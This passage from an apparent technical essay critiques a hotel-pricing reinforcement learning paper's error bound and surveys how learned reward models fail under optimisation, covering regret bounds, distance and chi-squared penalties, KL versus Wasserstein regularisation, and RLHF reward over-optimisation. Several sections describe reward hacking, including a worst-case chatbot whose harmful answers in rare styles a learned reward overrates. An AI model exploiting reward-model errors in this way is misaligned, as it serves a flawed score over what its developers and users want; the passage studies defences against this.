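
- In the nested logit simulator, similar rooms compete more closely with each other than with other options. The choice-assisted method earned 2.3 percent less than the baseline.
- In the mixed simulator, 60 percent of customers are business travellers and 40 percent are leisure travellers, who care more about price. It earned 1.4 percent less.
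- In the dynamic simulator, the share of business travellers varies over time between 20 and 80 percent. It earned 2.6 percent less.

They describe this as consistent underperformance, but the gaps are only $181 to $335, while the reported spread of each method's results is roughly $4,300 to $4,500, with ten random seeds per method. They report no significance test, and they calculate that the smallest difference they could reliably detect is 3.8 percent. If the methods were equally good and the three tests independent, all three gaps would still be in the same direction a quarter of the time.

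A variant of the choice-assisted method corrects its predictions once the actual revenue is known, which should protect it from a bad model. It did better than the uncorrected version in the nested logit simulator but worse in the other two. In the dynamic simulator, it trailed the baseline by 4.25 percent.

A choice model may still be wrong, so Shen and Jaillet advise hotels to check its assumptions before using it and to monitor its predictions afterwards. If the predictions drift too far from actual behaviour, the hotel should rely on them less or go back to waiting for the real revenue.

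### A changed reward instead of new inputs

None of these experiments tests Proposition 30 directly. The proposition assumes that the true reward function stays the same, but the simulated shifts change it.

Suppose a customer is deciding whether to book a $500 room. The demand intercept adds 2 to the utility of booking, and everything else, including the price, subtracts 2. The total is 0, so the customer books with probability one half and the expected revenue is $250. Halving the intercept lowers the utility to −1 and the probability to 0.27. The expected revenue falls to $134, but the choice model still predicts $250.

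The customer's features haven't changed, so δ is zero. The model was exact before the shift, so ε is zero too. Proposition 30 would then limit the error to zero, but the actual error is $116. The extra term for a changed reward, Δ, would cover this error, but the proposition doesn't include it.

One could repair the argument by treating the intercept as the weight on an extra feature that normally equals 1. Multiplying the intercept by 1.3 then means raising this feature from 1 to 1.3, a distance of 0.3, which may be where the paper's value of δ comes from. The reward function stays the same and only the input changes. But the choice model can predict the new revenue only if it receives the feature's new value, so the hotel would have to know how much demand had changed. The fixed model in the experiments keeps the old intercept.

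Another problem is that the choice model supplies rewards only during training. Shen and Jaillet describe training under the original conditions and evaluating under the shifted ones, so the model's accuracy after the shift can't affect the results, although they cite the bound to explain the gains. Under the original conditions, the revenue it fills in has the same distribution as the simulator's real revenue, because both come from the same model. The main difference between the two methods is that one gets this revenue sooner.

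A direct test would keep customers' behaviour fixed and change which customers arrive, for example by adding last-minute bookings. Both methods would have to keep learning after the change, so that the choice model's predictions for the new customers mattered. The simulator would also have to differ from the choice model, because if m and r are the same function, the error is zero at any distance from the training data.

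### Upper bounds and actual errors

Proposition 30 compares two upper bounds, so even where it applies, the method with the lower bound can have the larger error. In the running example, the true reward is x², the reward model is the line x − 1/8, and δ is 0.5 at the test input 1.5. This meets the proposition's condition that δ be below (2.25 − 0.125)/(1 + 3), or about 0.53. The line therefore has the lower bound, 2.125 compared with 2.25 for a learner without a guarantee. But the line's actual error is 0.875, while the error of the network with eight linear pieces is about 0.31.

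Shen and Jaillet acknowledge this limitation. They call the comparison idealised and note that neural networks may generalise beyond their training data in ways that are hard to describe theoretically. They claim that explicit structure comes with a provable guarantee that implicit generalisation lacks.

The limit of R_max on the baseline's error also needs a further assumption. The baseline has no reward model, so Shen and Jaillet work out the reward that its Q-values imply:

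implied reward = Q(s, a) − γ · (average over s′ of the highest Q-value in s′).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and R_max, total discounted revenue can range from 0 to 100 R_max. Even if every Q-value stays in that range, the implied reward can be anywhere from −99 R_max to 100 R_max, and its error can reach 100 R_max. Clipping the implied reward to the range of possible rewards would make the limit of R_max hold, but the proposition doesn't include this step.

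The Q-values may not stay in their own range either. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, explains that they can grow without limit when a neural network learns them from data gathered under a different policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with two states whose estimated values are w and 2w. The first state leads to the second and all rewards are zero, so w should be zero. If the algorithm updates only the first state, it moves w towards 2γw. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1.98w, so any nonzero w keeps moving away from zero.

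In their experiments on Atari games, plain Q-learning produced values outside the feasible range in 61 percent of runs. Some estimates exceeded a million, but they typically came back down, and none grew without limit. Q-learning was among the most stable methods when it computed its targets with a separate copy of the network that was updated only occasionally, as both hotel methods do.

The choice-assisted method has no advantage here, because it also chooses prices with a Q-network of the same design. The logit formula limits how fast the predicted rewards can change, but it does not limit the network that learns from them.

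The Q-networks in the hotel experiments also received no unfamiliar features. The 27 possible room counts and 13 prices make 351 combinations, and a demand shift doesn't add any. It changes how often each combination occurs and how much revenue it brings. Neither policy can observe demand directly, so after a shift each still chooses the same price as before for a given number of rooms left.

Shen and Jaillet prove that Q-learning converges when it stores its values in a table, but their experiments use neural networks. They list this mismatch as a limitation. They had only 351 values to store, so they could have used a table in the experiments too.

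## From reward error to the policy that is chosen

An error in the reward model costs a hotel money only if it leads to a worse price. If the model overestimates the revenue at every price by $100, the best price still has the highest score, so the hotel loses nothing. The regret of a choice is the true reward of the best option minus that of the chosen one. Regret depends on how the errors differ between options, so a bound on the error gives only an upper bound on the regret.

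### One choice and many

Suppose the error is at most η at every option. Let c be the option with the highest score and b the option with the highest true reward. Then

r(b) − r(c) = [r(b) − m(b)] + [m(b) − m(c)] + [m(c) − r(c)].

The first and last brackets are at most η each, and the middle one is at most zero because no option scores higher than c. The regret is therefore at most 2η. For example, if two options are worth 0.7 and 0.5 but both score 0.6, each error is 0.1 and picking the worse one gives a regret of 0.2. The proof needs the error limit to hold only at c and the best option, but nobody knows in advance which option is best.

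A pricing policy makes many choices in a row. Its value is its expected total reward, discounted by γ at each step. If we know the dynamics exactly (how each choice leads to the next state), the model's estimate of a policy's value is off by at most

η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the bound η/(1 − γ) on the value error is 100η, so an error of $2 per decision can become an error of $200 in the value. Choosing the policy the model rates best can then lose up to $400 compared with the truly best policy. The range of possible values also grows by a factor of 100, so the value error is no larger relative to its range than the reward error is relative to the range of rewards.

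Learning the dynamics adds a second error. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, bound it for a fixed policy and a known reward. Let τ be the largest Wasserstein-1 distance (W₁) between the predicted and the true distribution of the next state, and let K be the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the true and the learned dynamics. After n steps, the predicted and true distributions are at most τ(1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹) apart. Multiplying by L_r, discounting and adding up the steps gives

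value error ≤ γ · L_r · τ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK)),

as long as γK is below 1. At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of L_r · τ is about 196 if K is 0.5 and 9,900 if K is 1. One of their examples is a robot on a grid with walls, where K is 2 because a wall can stop one of two neighbouring robots while the other moves on. The formula then gives no finite limit for any γ of one half or more.

If the reward is learned too, its error adds a term η/(1 − γ) to the error from the dynamics. The bound η must hold at the states the learned dynamics predict if the formula uses L_r, or at the states the policy actually visits if it uses L_m. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) gives a similar sum for the long-run average cost per step. That sum has no factor of 1/(1 − γ), but it multiplies the W₁ error of the dynamics by the Lipschitz constant of a value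 function, which may be large.

### Selecting for errors

Optimisation shifts the distribution towards inputs whose reward is overestimated, because it selects inputs by their scores and overestimation raises a score. A shift can also be unrelated to the reward model's errors, as when a new season brings different customers to a hotel. Suppose a chatbot writes 512 equally good replies, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The reply with the highest score is overrated by about 0.30 on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces reward hacking to developers first estimating an objective from data and then optimising it.

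The distance to the training data can grow too. Suppose the reward model is still m(x) = x − 1/8, with training inputs between 0 and 1, but the true reward follows x² only up to 1 and then falls by 1 for each unit increase in x. The training data are the same as before. The model's score keeps rising with x, so the policy picks the largest x available. If the largest x is 1.5, the true reward is 0.5 and the regret is 0.5. If it is 3, the true reward is −1 and the regret is 2.

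Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, observed such a drift in language models. They treated a large reward model's preferences as the truth and trained smaller models on 30,000 comparisons it had labelled. They also trained each small model to predict the next token in its training responses, and counted a new response as unsupported if it contained any token to which that model assigned zero probability. The share of unsupported responses rose as training went on. The small models' preferences matched the large one's on 75.91 percent of comparisons involving supported responses and 58.10 percent of those involving unsupported ones.

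Uncertainty doesn't always grow with distance, though. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compares policies trained with weaker and stronger penalties for diverging from the original policy. Stronger penalties produced responses closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, but several reward models trained for the same task disagreed more about them. The paper suggests that the low diversity of these responses is part of the cause. As with InfoRM, distance here is measured to the centre of the data, not to the nearest training example.

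### Low training error, high regret

The paper that Lukas summarised, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), examines when a low average error guarantees low regret. It calls a training distribution safe if every reward model whose average error is below some limit α leads to a policy with regret below a second limit. (The paper measures errors relative to the range of rewards, and regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.)

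If there are finitely many inputs, each with positive probability, the distribution is safe for a small enough α. But α has to shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest input. With a million inputs, that probability is at most one in a million, and keeping the regret below 10 percent requires an average error below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. The paper shows that this condition is tight up to a factor of √2.

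For a fixed α, a distribution is unsafe if some bad policy visits only inputs that together have a probability below α. A reward model can give the maximum reward on those inputs and equal r everywhere else. Its average error is then below α, yet the bad policy is optimal under it. If a chatbot can write harmful answers in 1,000 styles that don't overlap, such as different languages or the cat-emoji style, at least one style has a probability of at most 0.001, because the probabilities add up to at most 1. No training distribution is therefore safe when α is 0.001.

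A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy doesn't remove the problem. The paper proves that training on the reference policy's responses is still unsafe if, for every prompt, that policy gives some bad answer a small enough probability. Comparisons that include such an answer are so rare that the reward model can give it a reward high enough to outweigh the penalty and still have low error. Lukas stresses that this is a worst-case analysis, which shows that such a reward model exists but not that training would produce it.

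A Lipschitz condition on the error rules out some of these models, because an isolated spike is too steep. Suppose a share p of the training distribution lies within a distance s of a rare answer. The average error on that share is at most α/p, and the error changes by at most L_e · s on the way to the rare answer, so

error at the rare answer ≤ α/p + L_e · s.

With α = 0.001, p = 0.01, s = 0.1 and L_e = 2, the error is at most 0.3 even if the answer never occurs in training, so the training data only have to come close to every answer. This bound helps with the cat emojis only if the feature map places that answer near ordinary harmful answers and L_e is valid there. If the 1,000 styles are far from each other, the original argument still applies.

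### Subtracting the possible error

A developer who knows L_e can avoid depending on the error at the chosen option. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest training input, and let

q(x) = ε + L_e · d(x),

so that |m(x) − r(x)| is never more than q(x). Instead of the option with the highest score, choose the option c with the highest value of m − q. For the best option b,

r(c) ≥ m(c) − q(c) ≥ m(b) − q(b) ≥ r(b) − 2q(b).

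The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step follows from how we chose c. The regret is therefore at most 2q(b), twice the penalty at the best option. The penalty at c does not appear in this bound, so the bound holds however badly the model overrates distant options. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that, for lower confidence bounds in general, the guarantee depends only on how much they underestimate the best policy.

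Since ε is the same for every option, it affects the guarantee but not the choice, which depends only on m, the distance and L_e. If the dynamics are known exactly, the same argument applies to a series of choices, and the regret is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the average penalty on the inputs that the best policy visits.

In the example, L_e is 2 whether the true reward peaks at 1 or follows x² up to 1.5. The penalised score rises up to x = 1 and then falls, so the cautious rule picks 1 however large the other options are. If the reward peaks at 1, this choice has zero regret, while maximising m over options up to 1.5 loses 0.5. The cautious rule can lose a lot of reward when the best option lies far from the data. If the reward keeps following x², it loses 1.25, within its limit of 2.25, while maximising m loses nothing.

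The cautious rule also does not minimise the worst possible regret. Suppose one option is worth between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0 and 1. The rule picks the first, but either option could turn out 0.6 worse than the other. Choosing between them by a coin toss limits the expected regret to 0.3.

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, uses a distance penalty in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns only from a fixed dataset. The theorem states that subtracting λ times the distance from the data from an estimated Q-value gives a lower bound on the true Q-value, provided λ is at least the sum of the two Lipschitz constants plus ε/d_min. The proof works only for inputs at least d_min from the data. At a data point the penalty is zero, so the estimate can still be too high by up to ε.

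The algorithm Wanjari tested, Geo-IQL, uses a different penalty. This penalty is the average distance to the 10 nearest data points, rescaled and set to zero for the most typical 30 percent of the data. Geo-IQL also applies the penalty only to actions in the dataset, so the theorem doesn't cover the algorithm. On a simulated one-legged robot, it scored 98.94 on a scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 80.09 for the same algorithm without the penalty. On two other robots, the differences were within the variation between runs.

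### Penalties that use probabilities

A cautious rule for choosing a policy can use the density-ratio bound, which doesn't require a distance. Under this bound, a policy's average error is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square training error. The rule subtracts this amount from each policy's average score and chooses the policy with the highest result. Its regret is at most twice the amount subtracted for the best policy. Lee and colleagues analyse a version with √χ² in place of √(1 + χ²), which works because they first subtract each function's average.

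No method can do much better. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any method of choosing a response, there are cases where the regret is at least a quarter of √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error, where χ² is the value for the better policy and is at least 15. It also proves that best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, can get worse once N is too large. The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, accepts or rejects sampled responses to imitate a policy with a χ² penalty. Its regret guarantee is of the best possible order, and its performance doesn't fall as N grows.

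One advantage of best-of-N over unrestricted training is that it can't make any response more than N times likelier. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that its χ² divergence from the base policy is at most (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). For N = 512 that is about 255, so the average error on the chosen responses is at most about 16 times the root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses.

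Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose χPO, which adds a χ² penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO) by changing one line. DPO trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They argue that DPO's KL penalty is too weak. If rewards go up to 1 and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times more likely. Under χPO's penalty, the factor is about 11.

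In tests on summarising online posts, χPO won 56.5 percent of comparisons and DPO won 55.8 percent with a fairly strong penalty and one pass through the data. With a penalty a tenth as strong and four passes, χPO still won 51.6 percent, while DPO won 0.5 percent.

χPO also has a regret guarantee, which shrinks like 1/√n with the number of comparisons and depends on how well the data cover the best policy, not every policy. But the guarantee contains a factor of e raised to twice the maximum reward. If rewards go up to 5, it is vacuous below roughly 500 million comparisons, even with perfect coverage and ignoring constants.

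Dai and colleagues' method, BSPO, gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value during training and leaves other tokens' values unchanged. Of the six methods they compared, it reached the highest reward according to the large model. It also kept improving at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already got worse. They prove that BSPO converges to the best supported policy as measured by the learned reward, but that reward was wrong on about a quarter of supported comparisons.

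Another approach is to train several reward models and penalise disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such penalties follow from one formula for the adjusted reward:

−β · ln(average of e^(−r/β) over the models).

The adjusted reward approaches the mean score when β is large and the lowest score when β is small. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. If two models give scores of 0 and 1 and β is 0.5, the adjusted reward is 0.28. This penalty fails if all the models overrate the same response, which Dai and colleagues consider likely when the response is far from the training data.

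| Method | What it penalises | Guarantee for the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious rule | Distance to the training data | Yes, if L_e is valid |
| InferenceTimePessimism | χ² divergence | Yes |
| χPO | χ² and KL divergence | Yes, with a very large constant |
| BSPO | Tokens absent from the training data | No, only for the learned reward |
| Geo-IQL | Distance to 10 neighbours | No, the theorem covers another penalty |
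| Ensembles | Disagreement between reward models | No |

The outlier penalty of Miao and colleagues is one of the methods that lack a guarantee. It improved results even in another test with fewer of the prompts that tend to cause reward hacking.

### From KL divergence to Wasserstein distance

Most developers use a KL penalty because they can compute it directly from token probabilities. KL divergence takes no account of distance, so it bounds W₁ only under an assumption about the features. Let f be any function of the features with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and let f̄ be its average under the reference policy. The assumption is that for every such f and every number t,

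reference average of exp(t(f − f̄)) ≤ exp(σ²t²/2).

Statisticians call f sub-Gaussian in this case, because extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality says that the new policy's average of any function g is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the reference average of e^g. Setting g = t(f − f̄) gives

t · (rise in the average of f) ≤ KL + σ²t²/2.

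Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2·KL)/σ limits the rise to √(2σ²·KL). W₁ is the largest such rise over all f, so

W₁ ≤ √(2σ²·KL).

This is a transport inequality, and it holds for every new policy if and only if the sub-Gaussian assumption is true. Bobkov and Götze proved this equivalence, and *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) presents their theorem.

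The Wasserstein bound then implies that the policy's average error is at most the average error on the reference policy's responses plus L_e · √(2σ²·KL). With L_e = 1 and σ = 0.1, the added term is 0.2 at a KL divergence of 2 and 0.4 at a KL divergence of 8, so quadrupling the divergence doubles the term. If the policy with the highest average score within a KL limit is chosen, its average true reward is at most twice this error bound below that of the best policy within the same limit.

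For text, any feature map with bounded vectors has a finite σ. If no two vectors are more than D apart, σ is at most D/2. Embeddings of length 1 have D = 2, so σ is at most 1. In the earlier example of 500 choices between two words, the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one is about 4.9. With σ = 1, the limit on W₁ is 3.1, which is useless because no two embeddings are more than 2 apart. With σ = 0.1, the limit is 0.31.

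A smaller σ is hard to confirm because it depends on rare responses. Suppose one response in a million lies at a distance D from all the others, which are identical. The standard deviation of that distance is 0.001D, but σ must be about 0.19D. A new policy could give the rare response 10 percent of the time at a KL divergence of only about 1.06, yet a sample of ordinary responses would probably not contain it.

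The reference policy's responses must also resemble the reward model's training data, or the bound must include the W₁ distance between the two. The prompts must stay the same too, since a KL limit on the policy doesn't restrict them.

The same derivation works for a single function without a feature map, and Mroueh applies it to the reward model's score. The KL divergence of best-of-512 sampling is at most 5.24, so the average score can rise by at most 3.24σ. For normally distributed scores, the actual rise is about 3.04σ. The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that the true reward rises at all.

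Applying the derivation to the error m − r shows which errors a KL penalty can limit the effect of. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution. Some policies then score arbitrarily high with a KL divergence from the original policy close to zero, but are no better than it. An error with Lipschitz constant L_e on sub-Gaussian features can't be heavy-tailed, because it is also sub-Gaussian, with L_e · σ in place of σ.

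Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, using random tokens and 16,000 responses from a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1 percent of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues treat light-tailed scores as strong evidence, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed.

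Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, replace the KL penalty with one based on Wasserstein distance. If the original policy always answers "cat", the KL divergence is infinite whether the new policy always answers "kitten" or "table", but the Wasserstein distance is smaller for "kitten". Their method won more comparisons than several KL-like penalties. However, it adds up distances between next-token distributions, whereas the error bound uses the distance between the features of whole responses. Replacing one token with a close neighbour adds little to this penalty, even if it reverses the meaning of the response.
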